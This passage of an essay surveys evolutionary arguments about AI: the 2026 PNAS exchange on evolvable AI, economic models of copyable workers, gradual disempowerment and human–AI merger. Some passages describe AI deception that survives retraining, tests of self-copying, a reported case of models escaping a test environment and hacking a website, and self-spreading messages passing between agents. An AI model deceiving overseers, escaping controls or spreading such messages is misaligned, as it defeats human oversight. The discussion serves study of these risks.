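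Improvements can also pass between lineages. Developers can merge models or share *adapters*, small sets of added numbers that change how a model behaves. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks compares this to bacteria that pick up resistance genes from very different bacteria instead of waiting for the right mutation. The *PNAS* paper suggests that a language model might go further by working out what it needs in order to spread and then finding the code.

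Boudry and Friederich had cited this same mixing as a reason to think AI evolution is not very Darwinian. The two claims can be reconciled, because mixing speeds up adaptation but also weakens the link between the success of a whole system and the success of its parts. When a resistance gene jumps from one strain to another, for example, the gene spreads quickly, but the strain it came from may gain nothing. If AI evolves mainly in this way, the adapter or the piece of code is a better candidate for the replicator than the AI that contains it.

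### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry repeated his case in May in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), and *PNAS* then published a condensed version as a commentary. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thought the April paper exaggerated how close it was. In *Reply to Boudry*, published on 2 July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued that even breeding can go wrong, because developers will only be able to judge complex systems by how they behave (their *phenotype*), and testing may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

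If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a serious failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its serious failure rate is below about three in 10,000. At that rate, a model used 100 million times a day would fail seriously about 30,000 times a day.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that dog breeders also worked from phenotypes alone for thousands of years, without understanding genetics. That is true, but a company that misses a fault puts it into every copy of the model at once, whereas a breeder's mistake affects one litter.

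The reply also warned that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, which they could use to gain further abilities, including the ability to reproduce with heritable variation. That would lead to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry thinks this misuses the word "deception". A moth with deceptive wing markings understands nothing, but the markings helped its ancestors leave more offspring, so the spread of its genes depends partly on whether the deception works. A language model that seems to deceive is imitating the people whose writing it learned from, and he says its future spread does not depend on whether the deception works.

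This last claim is too strong. Hendrycks had already pointed out that a model that only appears useful may spread just as well as one that is useful. If users prefer a chatbot that tells them what they want to hear, and the company trains the next version on their preferences, then misleading people helps that tendency survive. Boudry's better argument is that companies retrain their models when they find deception, which selects against it. But retraining also selects for deception that the companies don't find. Which effect is larger depends on how well they detect deception, not on how deception is defined.

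Tests in 2025 and 2026 found AI models able to copy themselves. Müller and colleagues cite these tests as a sign that the threat is near, though they acknowledge that the ability did not evolve. A few months earlier, according to The Brighter Side of News, they had written in their paper that no known agent could fully replicate itself and that people still did all the maintenance. Readers of Boudry's response also cited an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Such cases show that agents can get past controls, but for evolution to follow, the copies would also have to differ from one another, pass on their differences and keep spreading for many generations.

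Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle. They argue that because some experts think society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome in the range of expert opinion. Boudry replies that caution can also do harm. He blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of deaths from fossil-fuel pollution, and says that suspending the AstraZeneca vaccine caused more blood clots than it prevented. But he allows that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve a special rule.

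In the end he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, the most urgent proposal in the *PNAS* paper, so the argument about precaution matters mostly for broader measures. Szathmáry's institute wants human control over AI reproduction to be centralised, "absolute and complete", which seems hard to reconcile with open-weight models that anyone can copy.

### What leaves successors

In his response Boudry also drew on the engineer Eric Drexler, who had independently reached similar conclusions. In *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, Drexler starts from the fact that every living thing descends from an unbroken chain of organisms that survived long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation underlies everything else that evolves. In machine learning, he writes, selection acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures—not whole systems facing survival pressures". Developers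 keep whatever performs well on the tasks they care about.

A training method can thus survive the deletion of every model made with it. A model that resisted deletion would not improve the method's chances of survival and might well reduce them. Drexler adds that a modern AI product may consist of dozens of models that start up on demand, do one small job and stop. Such a product may contain no single lasting thing that could have an interest in its own survival.

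This is probably the best argument against expecting animal-like drives to evolve in AI as developers now make it. An agent is under selection for survival only if surviving leads to more agents like it. Longer runs alone therefore don't answer the argument, though one of Boudry's readers objected that agents already pursue goals for an hour or so and will soon do so for much longer. Survival may lead to more such agents in Hendrycks's example of the system that nobody dares to switch off, if companies build successors from whatever is still running.

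Drexler's argument weakens Blackmore's forecast much less, because that forecast doesn't depend on machines having drives. If useful components, such as training methods or pieces of code, spread through the economy and each generation relies less on people, genes could lose resources and influence even if no AI system resisted being switched off.

Genes could also be displaced without blind selection. Boudry and Friederich think that superintelligent machines would design their own successors rather than rely on trial and error, which they present as a reason to expect natural selection to fade as intelligence grows. This gives little reason to expect genes to keep their place, and they grant that some such futures could loosely be described as AI outcompeting humans.

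### Can this system become a lineage?

Everyone in the dispute agrees that AI systems reproducing and competing without human control would be dangerous. They disagree about how much choice competition leaves developers, whether testing can catch unwanted traits before release, and how close any system is to sustaining itself in the wild.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter that *PNAS* published a week after the exchange, suggest that developers should assess this directly. Instead of asking only how capable a model is, they would ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" They propose checking for five properties:

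- The system can copy itself or start new instances without help.
- Its prompts, memories, tools, code or adapters persist from one instance to the next.
- It can vary these, for example by rewriting or retraining itself.
- Something makes some variants more successful than others, such as test scores, user engagement or the ability to avoid deletion.
- It can act on the outside world, through a browser, rented computers or a robot.

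Developers of high-impact agents would record the descent of every part that persists. They would also have to meet fixed conditions before release. For example, no agent could acquire its own cloud computing or deploy itself unsupervised, and developers would have to be able to revoke any variant.

The list suits what is known so far because it covers text and components as well as whole models. The strains of self-spreading messages that changed over 20 generations had the first four properties once the experimenters had arranged the meetings. The models carrying these messages never copied themselves, so an assessment of the models alone would have missed the strains.

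Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds, but the five properties are closer to a checklist. Tierra had the first four and was harmless inside its own computer. A useful addition would be the average number of working copies that each copy produces without human approval. If that average is below one, an escaped population eventually dies out. Before it does, each escaped copy leads to about two copies in total, counting itself, if the average is 0.5, and about 20 if it is 0.95. Each of these copies is another chance for a variant to appear that spreads well enough to persist, so a safe limit would have to be well below one.

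## What an economy of copyable workers would select for

If each copy of an AI system earns more than it costs to run, companies will pay for more copies, so AI systems will multiply without having to escape from anyone. Genes could then lose ground through ordinary buying and hiring. People who expect this often cite a precedent from the origin of life, when one hereditary material may have replaced another.

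### Genetic takeover

The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith doubted that life began with DNA or RNA, because both are hard to make and cells need elaborate machinery to copy them. In *Genetic Takeover and the Mineral Origins of Life* (1982), he proposed that the first genes were clay crystals. As a crystal grows, each new layer can repeat the irregularities of the layer beneath. When the crystal breaks, the pieces keep growing with the same pattern. If some patterns made the clay break up more easily, or stick better to a stream bed, they would leave more copies than others, and clay would meet Lewontin's three conditions.

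On this theory, organic molecules started as by-products that helped the clay to spread. Some later became able to copy themselves, and they stored information better than clay did. Organisms relied on these molecules more and more, and eventually needed no clay. Cairns-Smith called this process, in which a hereditary material gives rise to a new one that then replaces it, a *genetic takeover*. He compared the clay to the scaffolding that holds up a stone arch until the builders have placed the last stone.

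There is little evidence that this happened. In 2007 the chemist Bart Kahr and his colleagues tested the copying by growing new crystals from pieces of old ones, using a simple salt rather than clay. The new crystals repeated the old flaws but added many more, so the copying was too inaccurate for selection to build on. The switch from RNA to DNA as the main store of genetic information is much more widely accepted. A reader commenting on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, called it the most recent takeover we can make out, and added that few RNA-based organisms survived it. RNA itself survived, and cells still use it to make proteins.

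The roboticist Hans Moravec applied the idea to machines in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected robots that could carry on human culture, build more robots and improve themselves "without us, and without the genes that built us". Human DNA would then be "out of a job". He subtitled *Human Culture* (1989) "A Genetic Takeover Underway", so he apparently thought the process had already begun.

The parallel holds in one respect, since machines are products of an older replicator that they might one day do without. But clay and organic molecules belonged to the same organisms, so each step of the takeover could benefit both. Robots and people are separate, and a factory that runs well without people does nothing for their genes unless some of them own it or receive part of what it makes. People, unlike clay, also have courts and governments that could protect their position. Whether machines would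 displace DNA therefore depends on what human work would be worth and who would own the machines.

### Wages when workers can be copied

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, expects computers to make human workers more useful at first and to replace them later, just as better vehicles made horses more useful when horses pulled carriages, and later replaced them. While computers do only some jobs, they tend to raise wages, because doing one job better makes the others more valuable. Once a machine can do a person's job, the machine's cost limits that person's pay.

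Suppose a machine costs $20 for an hour of work that a person could also do, and the cost halves every year. After five years the machine costs about 63 cents an hour. Wages for the same work can't stay above that unless customers will pay extra for a human.

This limit depends on how easily owners can make more machines. If only a few existed, employers would bid up the price of hiring them and people would still have plenty of work. But if a machine earns $1 an hour and costs 63 cents, its owner gains by adding another, and so does every other owner. The extra machines push wages down until one more only just covers its cost. Malthus described a similar process among people, expecting their numbers to grow until wages fell to subsistence. That growth took generations, while a program can run on new hardware as soon as somebody has built the hardware.

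Hanson puts this into a standard growth model. Total output is

*Y* = *A* *L*^*α* *K*^*β* *M*^*γ*,

where *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers, *K* is all other capital and *A* is the general level of technology. Labour includes both people and machines that can replace them. Once such machines are worth making, competition sets the wage equal to what a machine must earn each year to repay its buyer:

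wage = (*I* + *d*)*P*.

Here *P* is the price of the machine, *d* is the rate at which that price is falling, and *I* is the interest rate. If a machine costs $100,000, interest is 10 per cent and prices are falling at 35 per cent a year, it has to earn about $45,000 a year. At that rate, prices halve every two years, and wages halve with them.

Using figures he considers conservative, Hanson calculates that the economy would grow by 4.3 per cent a year before machines can replace people and by 45 per cent a year afterwards, doubling every 18 months. The number of machine workers would grow even faster, doubling about every ten months, because output rises while output per worker falls. Wages could drop below what a person needs to live on if machines needed less.

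Two changes to the model make a large difference. The first lets people keep some jobs because customers want a human to do them. If this work keeps earning 5 per cent of total output, wages rise with the economy again, doubling roughly every 28 months while the economy still doubles every 27. A small niche would therefore be enough to support human workers, provided customers kept wanting humans to do this work as they grew richer.

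Copying workers lowers wages less if capital and other inputs grow too. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains how wages depend on diminishing returns. Suppose the number of workers rises a hundredfold, output is proportional to labour with an exponent of 0.6, and nothing else changes. Wages then fall by 84 per cent. If capital also rises a hundredfold and has an exponent of 0.4, output rises a hundredfold and wages don't fall. If capital's exponent is 0.3, wages fall by 37 per cent because something else, such as land, has not kept up. Better technology could still outweigh that loss. Epoch AI calls its argument plausible but not airtight, which seems right because the result depends on what stays scarce and how fast technology improves.

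### Which minds would multiply

Hanson has also studied an economy of *brain emulations*, hypothetical programs that reproduce particular people's minds and that anyone with the hardware could copy. He argued in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that most people's reluctance to be copied would not keep wages up. Suppose running an emulation costs $1 an hour, and a million emulated people refuse to make copies for less than $5 an hour, but one other person is happy to be copied for anything above $1. If her copies double every week, they number more than a million after 20 weeks, and the others have lost their bargaining power.

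A worker could multiply because of a preference, although skill would matter too. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of a few hundred very productive people. They would typically think about a thousand times as fast as we do, and their economy might double every month. Genes would play little part in this competition, because a person with a billion working copies would leave no more DNA than before. Selection would therefore act directly on whole minds and on what they learned.

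In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers where such selection could lead. In one of his scenarios, emulations hand over parts of their thinking to specialised programs. A standard module may do arithmetic or negotiate better than a program modelled on somebody's brain, and emulations that buy modules outcompete those that don't. If this continues, the economy may end up with highly capable systems, none of which are conscious. In another scenario, minds remain conscious but give up play, humour, friendship and art because these take time away from work.

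Suppose two emulations each cost $1 an hour to run. One works 24 hours a day and can accept any wage above $1. The other spends eight hours a day on leisure, so it must earn $24 in 16 hours, which takes a wage of $1.50. At a wage of $1.20, the first multiplies and the second runs out of money, unless leisure makes it at least 25 per cent more productive or somebody else pays for the leisure. Competition would therefore favour only as much rest as improves the work.

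Bostrom notes that evolution has often produced extravagant displays such as the peacock's tail, and that human art and humour may partly serve a similar purpose of showing qualities that are hard to fake. Art and humour could disappear if emulations found a more efficient way to prove their abilities. He concludes that only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making body at the top, could reliably steer evolution away from such outcomes. It would have to prevent rivals from growing outside its rules, but it wouldn't have to be a dictatorship.

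Both scenarios depend on strong competition for something scarce. An emulation with savings can play all day and still pay for its electricity. These results also don't require emulations of people. Companies already run many copies of a language model at once, and the same arithmetic of wages applies to them, but it is much less clear that a model loses anything by having no leisure.

### Food, electricity and land

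Scarcity is central to the economist Anton Korinek's model. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats people and machines symmetrically, as entities that use resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and that supply labour. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* quotes his comparison: people consume food and machines absorb electricity, "but the basic economic function is the same". In the earlier model of competing replicators, what mattered was how far their resources overlapped. Here the overlap is a factor *T* that nobody can produce more of, such as land. Output is

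*Y* = *T*^*α*(*A*h*L*h + *A*m*L*m)^(1 − *α*),

where *L* is the number of humans (h) or machines (m) and *A* is how productive each one is. A population grows if its members receive more than they need for subsistence, and shrinks if they receive less.

Suppose *α* is one half, *T* is 1, and each person does one unit of work and needs one unit of output to live. Without machines, the economy supports a population of 1 (say, a billion people). Suppose machines then become available that do ten times as much work for the same upkeep. If people own the land and the machines, they add machines until the last one adds just enough output to cover its upkeep. Total output rises to 5. The machines use 2.4 of it, which leaves 2.6 units per person. Only 0.1 of this comes from wages, and the rest is rent on the land.

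If machines own the land instead, their number grows to about 10, and a person's wage falls to 0.05, a twentieth of what they need to live, so people die out. When people own the land, the same technology makes them 2.6 times as rich.

Korinek assumes that people multiply when they have more than they need. On that assumption, the first economy would end up with 2.8 billion people, none of them better off. Today's birth rates suggest that people would probably have higher incomes rather than more children. This protects their living standards, but it also means genes might gain very little from an economy that people own.

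In Korinek's more general model, machines keep becoming more productive, and human wages and population fall towards zero unless people keep machines from owning anything, machines have no use for the scarce resources that go into human goods, or machines depend on something that only human labour can provide. Korinek rejects the idea that an economy needs people as customers, since machines could buy parts and electricity from one another. His *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018) adds that machines could also take resources without owning or buying anything, as computer viruses do.

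So far, the overlap is small. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that any model of the digital economy has to include data centres' electricity demand, because AI depends on physical resources. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). The International Energy Agency expects them to use about 1,000 by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities causing around three-quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026).

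Data centres used an average of about 55 gigawatts of electricity in 2025. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8.2 billion people use about 820 gigawatts of food energy, roughly 15 times as much as the data centres. A hectare of solar panels in a fairly sunny place supplies about 100 kilowatts, averaged over day and night, so 5,500 square kilometres of panels could in principle power every data centre. That area equals about 0.01 per cent of the world's farmland, and many of the panels could be built in desert instead.

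Growth could change this. After ten doublings of electricity use, the panels would cover an area equal to more than a tenth of all farmland. That would take about 50 years at the pace the agency expects until 2030, or 15 years if electricity use doubled every 18 months, as output does in Hanson's model. More efficient chips would delay serious competition between machines and people for land, and growth would probably slow before then, because grids already can't connect all the data centres that companies want to build.

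### A smaller share of a larger economy

People who own machines can lose ground to faster-growing rivals and still become much richer. Suppose human owners earn 20 per cent a year on their capital and spend 5 percentage points of that return, while rivals earn the same and reinvest everything. The rivals could be machines that own property, or companies that nobody draws money from. With continuous compounding, the owners' wealth after *t* years has grown by a factor of e^(0.15*t*) and the rivals' by e^(0.20*t*). The ratio of the owners' wealth to the rivals' is therefore multiplied by e^(−0.05*t*).

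After 50 years, the ratio of the owners' wealth to the rivals' has fallen to about 8 per cent of its starting value, but the owners' wealth has grown about 1,800-fold. Someone who started with $100,000 and spent $5,000 a year would have $181 million and spend $9 million a year. If people owned 90 per cent of everything at the start, they would still own about 42 per cent.

People can therefore lose much of their share of wealth without coming close to extinction, but the example generously assumes that food and land stay cheap, and that courts and governments protect human property for the whole 50 years, even against rivals that eventually own more than people do. Absolute wealth determines how much people can buy of goods whose supply can grow, but if the price of land rises in line with total wealth, the amount of land they can buy depends on their share. Owners whose share falls from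 90 to 42 per cent could then buy only about half as much land as before, and after 100 years they could buy about 6 per cent of the original amount.

The growth may not last either. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek consider scenarios in which AI speeds up growth until land or energy begins to limit it. If returns fell to 3 per cent and people kept consuming 5 per cent of their capital, they would become poorer in absolute terms as well.

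The example also leaves out people who own no capital, who would still have none if everyone's holdings grew 1,800-fold. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite an inequality index of 0.42 for American incomes, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares, on a scale where 1 means one person has everything. They expect the share of income that goes to computers, robots and other physical capital to approach 100 per cent once AI can do all essential work. Redistribution would then have to either give everyone a stake in capital or tax it to pay everyone an income. They add that for people who miss out, it makes no difference whether the profits go to foreigners or to AI systems that own themselves.

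The tax could be fairly small in a rich enough economy. Paying each of 8.2 billion people $2,000 a year would cost $16.4 trillion, or about 14 per cent of a world output of $120 trillion. If output grew tenfold and living costs stayed the same, the payments would take 1.4 per cent. In case living costs change, Korinek also suggests reserving some property for humans that they cannot sell or lose to machines.

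### Cowen's demand for a model

Hendrycks argued that competition would favour selfish AI, but he made his case mostly in words, which frustrated the economist Tyler Cowen. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, on Marginal Revolution, Cowen asked why Hendrycks hadn't built a formal model when evolutionary biology and economics are full of them and his conclusion was so extreme.

Cowen wanted any such model to include people's tendency to copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. Many customers would together control selection, as a breeder does. He doubted that they would choose ruthless AIs, since most people don't look for ruthless employees. He also wanted the model to include contracts, which people can use to give an AI good incentives, as they do with one another. For example, a manager who pays a factory's owner a fixed fee and keeps the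 rest of the earnings has no reason to waste anything.

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which machines make both consumer goods and more machines. Each machine's software sets how much of its output goes into new machines, which inherit the setting. In an efficient economy, each machine replaces itself and the rest of its output goes to consumers. But a copying error can produce a machine with a slightly higher setting, and that machine leaves more successors.

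If buyers can read the software perfectly, a machine that makes too many machines and too few consumer goods sells at a low price, so firms use less of it and the type dies out. But if buyers can only judge machines by noisy signs of performance, the efficient economy is never stable, however small the noise. In the only stable outcome, machines make only machines and people consume nothing, even though consumers own all the firms and all the electricity in this model.

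Very small changes produce the result. Suppose that raising the setting by a fraction *ε* increases a machine's successors by *ε*, while lower prices reduce them by 5*ε*². At *ε* = 0.3, the machine gains 30 per cent more successors but loses 45 per cent, and the market removes it. At *ε* = 0.1, it gains 10 per cent and loses only 5 per cent, so it spreads. Once it is common, another small increase can spread in the same way.

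This is a serious answer to Cowen's complaint, and he welcomed an earlier version of it in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), writing, "We finally have a model of some of these claims." He suggested that rising costs might stop machines that only make more machines from multiplying, and he repeated his request for contracts. He also proposed a version in which mutant machines reproduce at the expense of other machines rather than at the expense of people.

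Contracts may not help much here, because they work on agents that respond to rewards, and the machines in the model have no wants. The machines spread because of a setting, much as a gene does. A more important weakness is that the model doesn't show how long the economy takes to reach its end state. In the example above, even a mutant with a net advantage of 5 per cent would need about 140 rounds of replacement to grow from one machine in a thousand to half of them. If machines lasted four years, that would take more than 500 years. Consumers would see their living standards fall for most of that time, yet in the model nobody investigates why or passes a law against it. However, software generations are much shorter, and people might not notice a slow loss in an economy that was otherwise growing fast.

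### When societies stop needing people

Laws and property rights depend on institutions, and those institutions may serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that impoverishes its people usually weakens itself, and the people can strike, leave or rebel. If AI does the work, most of this pressure to serve people disappears, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this danger *gradual disempowerment*.

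So far, customs that kill their followers or leave them unable to work have also tended to disappear with them. If machines could run the economy and produce most of what people read and watch, harmful ideas could keep spreading without healthy human carriers, like a parasite with a second host species. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of human influence in the economy, culture and politics to reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need human staff can use their profits to lobby for rules that suit machines, and AI-made culture can make those rules seem normal.

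*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper, accepts the point about culture but finds the economic argument unconvincing. People would lose their wages but would still own capital, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages at all, rapid copying would push those wages towards subsistence, as in Hanson's model, so most income would go to human owners. Governments could also tax AI earnings. Because people would still have money, they would control the demand for culture even if machines supplied it. On this view, extreme concentration of wealth and power among a few people is much more likely than everyone losing power.

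A few million rich families would be enough to keep the human species going, but the survival of most people's genes would depend on the generosity of the few who owned the machines.

The reply also assumes that legal ownership will keep giving people real control. British tax officials collect money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much they collect or how the government spends it. Insecure property matters more to people who can't work. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a retired person who loses a pension may have nothing else to live on. If machines replaced workers, everyone would depend on property as the retired person does, and the police protecting that property might be machines too.

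*How to Count AIs*, a 2026 paper on the law of AI agents, proposes putting AI agents inside companies that humans own. It answers the same worry about this proposal by arguing that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI, and that an owner has little reason to let an AI spend the company's assets on its own goals. This is a good reason to expect resistance. But Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes would still influence governments that no longer needed voters for anything else, and people's ability to vote doesn't resolve that doubt.

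Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that the forecast counts only feedback that makes the problem worse. He thinks people who expect to lose their place will organise, perhaps long before the machines arrive. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. He expects conflict, reversals and different outcomes in different countries, which seems more realistic than a smooth decline. But conflict doesn't guarantee that people would win, and it could push rival governments to automate their armies sooner.

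The reply to Kulveit and colleagues also tries to build a stronger version of their argument, in which everyone loses power, and its author found this version more convincing than expected. It closely resembles a theory of memes. If people who hand more decisions to AI get ahead of their neighbours, even though humanity as a whole loses control, then beliefs that justify handing over control, such as the idea that machines deserve to inherit the world, would spread along with their holders' success. Careful investors would keep some control but become a shrinking minority. Under these conditions, a meme could help machines displace genes while benefiting each person who adopted it, at least for a while. The reply accepts that such a future is possible but argues that leaders would have strong reasons to coordinate against it, and time to do so.

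### Replicators that live on machines

Machines that displaced people could be displaced too. The Overcoming Bias reader who described the switch from RNA to DNA observed that large, slow-reproducing organisms have always had to contend with small, fast-evolving ones. Memes are now the fast-evolving competitors for us, and machines would face some other kind. Hanson replied that parasitism was a poor summary of the problem that worried him, but he thought AI would plausibly suffer from cultural drift too, unless it did "something big to solve it".

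The self-spreading messages that researchers bred among AI agents are an early example. A robot may take months to build and a large model months to train, but a message can pass between two agents in seconds. Messages could therefore go through many thousands of generations while the machines carrying them go through one. Memes already outpace genes in the same way, and here the machines would be in the slower position.

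An economy of copies might be especially vulnerable to messages that spread from worker to worker. Suppose each infected worker passes a message to ten others. If 5 per cent of workers are susceptible, each infection leads to 0.5 new ones and the message dies out. If 40 per cent of workers are copies of one susceptible mind, each infection leads to four new ones. By multiplying the most productive mind, competition would also have given such a message more workers to infect.

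But copies are also easier to protect, because an owner could send a billion identical workers the kind of short warning that worked in the experiments. A worker that checks every message for hidden instructions would still get less done. Owners competing on price would be tempted to leave the checks out while infections were rare, so the cheapest workers might also be the easiest to infect.

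## Whether humans and machines could merge into one evolving unit

Competition between two replicators can also end with them combining. Blackmore listed a merger of humans and machines among her six possible outcomes. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have since asked what such a merger would require, using one that happened inside single cells as their main precedent.

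### From bacterium to mitochondrion

About two billion years ago, a simple cell called an archaeon formed a permanent partnership with a bacterium that was unusually good at releasing energy (Rao, *Our Eukaryotic Moment*, 2026). The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply most of the usable energy in our cells. Biologists still disagree about the order of events, including whether the host was already a complex cell when the bacterium arrived.

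At first each partner could probably live without the other. Now mitochondria reproduce only inside cells. When a cell divides, each daughter cell gets some of them, and a child inherits them through the mother's egg. The bacterium also lost most of its genes. Human mitochondria have 37 left, while free-living bacteria typically have thousands. Some of the missing genes moved to the cell's nucleus, and others disappeared.

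Biologists call this kind of change a *transition in individuality*, in which units that used to reproduce separately become parts of something that reproduces as a whole. The first many-celled organisms also arose this way, but their cells were close relatives. The mitochondrion is a better comparison for people and machines because the partners were unrelated. Biologists call such mergers "egalitarian", which is a little misleading here because the archaeon's side ended up with nearly all the control.

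When two partners reproduce together, each depends on the other's survival. A mitochondrion that kills its cell, for example, dies with it. But when two strains of mitochondria share a cell, the strain that copies itself faster can crowd out the one that supplies more energy. Inheriting mitochondria from only one parent largely prevents this.

### How a group starts to reproduce

Natural selection can act on pairs of partners only if the pairs themselves meet Lewontin's three conditions. Pairs must differ, some must leave more new pairs than others, and new pairs must resemble the ones they came from. If partners reproduce separately and their offspring pair up at random, a good combination lasts only one generation.

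Natural selection can't explain how groups first came to reproduce, because it can't act on groups until they do. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests that the surroundings can at first cause groups to reproduce, which is called *ecological scaffolding*. He imagines bacteria in a pond that can get enough oxygen only by forming mats around spaced-out reeds. When a mat grows too heavy and perishes, a cell from another mat colonises the empty reed. The new mat grows from that one cell, so it resembles the mat the cell came from. The reeds thus make the mats into separate units that reproduce, although the bacteria themselves have no ability to form organisms. Over time, slow-growing cells that build lasting mats replace fast-growing cells that build flimsy ones.

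Rainey's colleagues Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell tested the principle with two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. They put mixtures of the two in 60 wells. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 communities closest to an equal mix and discarded the other 30. They then started two new communities from each one they kept, using about 100 cells for each new community. Mixed communities lasted under this selection. When the experimenters instead chose the 30 at random, the green cells, which grew faster than the red ones, had taken over every community after 35 rounds.

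The two strains had not started to cooperate, and only the experimenters' choices kept them together. Rainey expects that continued selection would favour cells that keep the mixture stable by themselves. This happened in a mathematical model he cites, and offspring communities still resembled their parents after the modellers removed the outside selection.

### Phones handed down to children

Rainey thinks that laws or customs could do for people and AI what the reeds do for bacteria. AI devices don't reproduce, but parents could copy what their devices have learned onto a new device for each child. If everyone had to do this, children would inherit both genes and AI from their parents, and some combinations would leave more descendants than others. Rainey calls such transitions "imminently realizable" and points out that parents already hand down phones with their apps. He suspects that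 inheritance from one parent would work best, as it does with mitochondria. He also worries that a government or religious group could alter what parents pass on.

Humans and AI are far from merging in this way today. A family's AI is mostly a model shared with millions of strangers. In the Price equation, a trait that everyone has to the same degree contributes nothing to selection, so the shared model can't help one family's line outgrow another's. Families do differ in the saved conversations, notes and settings that personalise the model, but these would have to survive many upgrades. Suppose a family changes its AI every three years and each change preserves 80 per cent of this personal material. After nine changes, or about one human generation, only 13 per cent would be left.

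Rainey's conditions may also be too easy to meet. Religion often passes from parents to children and affects how many children people have, so it meets the conditions better than a phone does. Yet few biologists would say that a Catholic and Catholicism form one organism. A religion can still spread to strangers, and its followers can leave, whereas a mitochondrion can reproduce only inside its host cell. People and AI would both have to lose this independence to merge fully. Companies that sell AI to anyone who will pay have a strong reason to prevent that.

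A similar problem is that people have used and improved hammers for a very long time without merging with them. Rainey replies that AI can learn from its user and respond immediately, so humans and AI could come to depend on each other much faster. This is a good reason to expect dependence, but dependence alone would not make them one evolving unit, because they could still reproduce separately. People in rich countries, for example, can hardly live without electricity but don't reproduce jointly with the power grid.

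Genes would be safer if AI passed only from parents to children. An AI companion that left its users with fewer children would then decline along with their families, as would a meme that spread only this way. But if a company sold the same companion to everybody's children, it could keep spreading even though its users had fewer children.

### One system for everyone

In a broader argument published in *PNAS* in 2025, Rainey and Hochberg suggest that people and an AI system could come to function as one evolutionary individual. Their opening paragraphs, which Bownds (2025) reprints in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, describe a single system embedded in institutions around the world. It would not copy itself, but it would learn from people, shape what they did and probably modify its own code. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary, *Between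 Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), people would provide reproduction and energy, while AI would handle information. Rainey and Hochberg add an important qualification in longer extracts that the forum user C C (2025) posted under the paper's title. They note that the bacterium began as an independent line of life, while people made AI.

A bigger difference is that a single worldwide system has no rivals and no offspring. Natural selection can't favour one combination of humanity and AI over another if there is only one. Bownds reads the argument as being about competing cultures, each combined with its own AI. That would supply the variation, but Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, argues that societies typically don't reproduce as groups. One society can outlast or absorb another, but it rarely produces daughter societies that resemble it, the way a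 beehive produces new hives. He draws on the biologist Daniel McShea's argument that the complex adaptations of a true organism come only from differences in reproduction, not from selection for stability or growth.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, takes account of this problem. "Autogenic" means that the new part comes from within a lineage, as AI comes from people. He describes three ways in which AI could affect human evolution:

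- A lasting AI system that doesn't reproduce could change which people do well and have children. This alters selection on humans without creating a new individual. Rainey thinks today's language models broadly fit this description, because companies keep retraining them and carry the improvements forward.
- AI systems that copy themselves and evolve could form partnerships with people, as the bacterium did with the archaeon.
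- Parents could pass AI on to their children as part of their development, as in his proposal of 2023.

The worldwide system of 2025 falls under the first description, so by Rainey's own later account it would not be enough for a merger.

Self-copying AI would have interests of its own, in Dawkins's sense of "selfish", and Rainey says that partnerships with it would need ways to punish or exclude cheats. He gives transmissible cancers as an example of what can go wrong. One began in the cells of a single dog, escaped the controls on their growth, and has been passing from dog to dog for thousands of years. A new lineage that starts inside an organism can therefore become its parasite. The *PNAS* paper on evolvable AI also warned against uncontrolled AI reproduction, so the route to merging that is most like the mitochondrion's is one that many people want to ban.

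Other writers use the comparison more loosely. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, argue that general AI may emerge from societies of agents, and that earlier major transitions were also highly social. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* reports on a September 2026 meeting, partly funded by Google, where participants considered whether AI might become "part of us". A group can become much more capable in this way without leaving descendants. It could also evolve as a unit without having a single mind, so Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what more a human–AI combination would need to count as a cognitive individual.

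### Businesses that leave offspring

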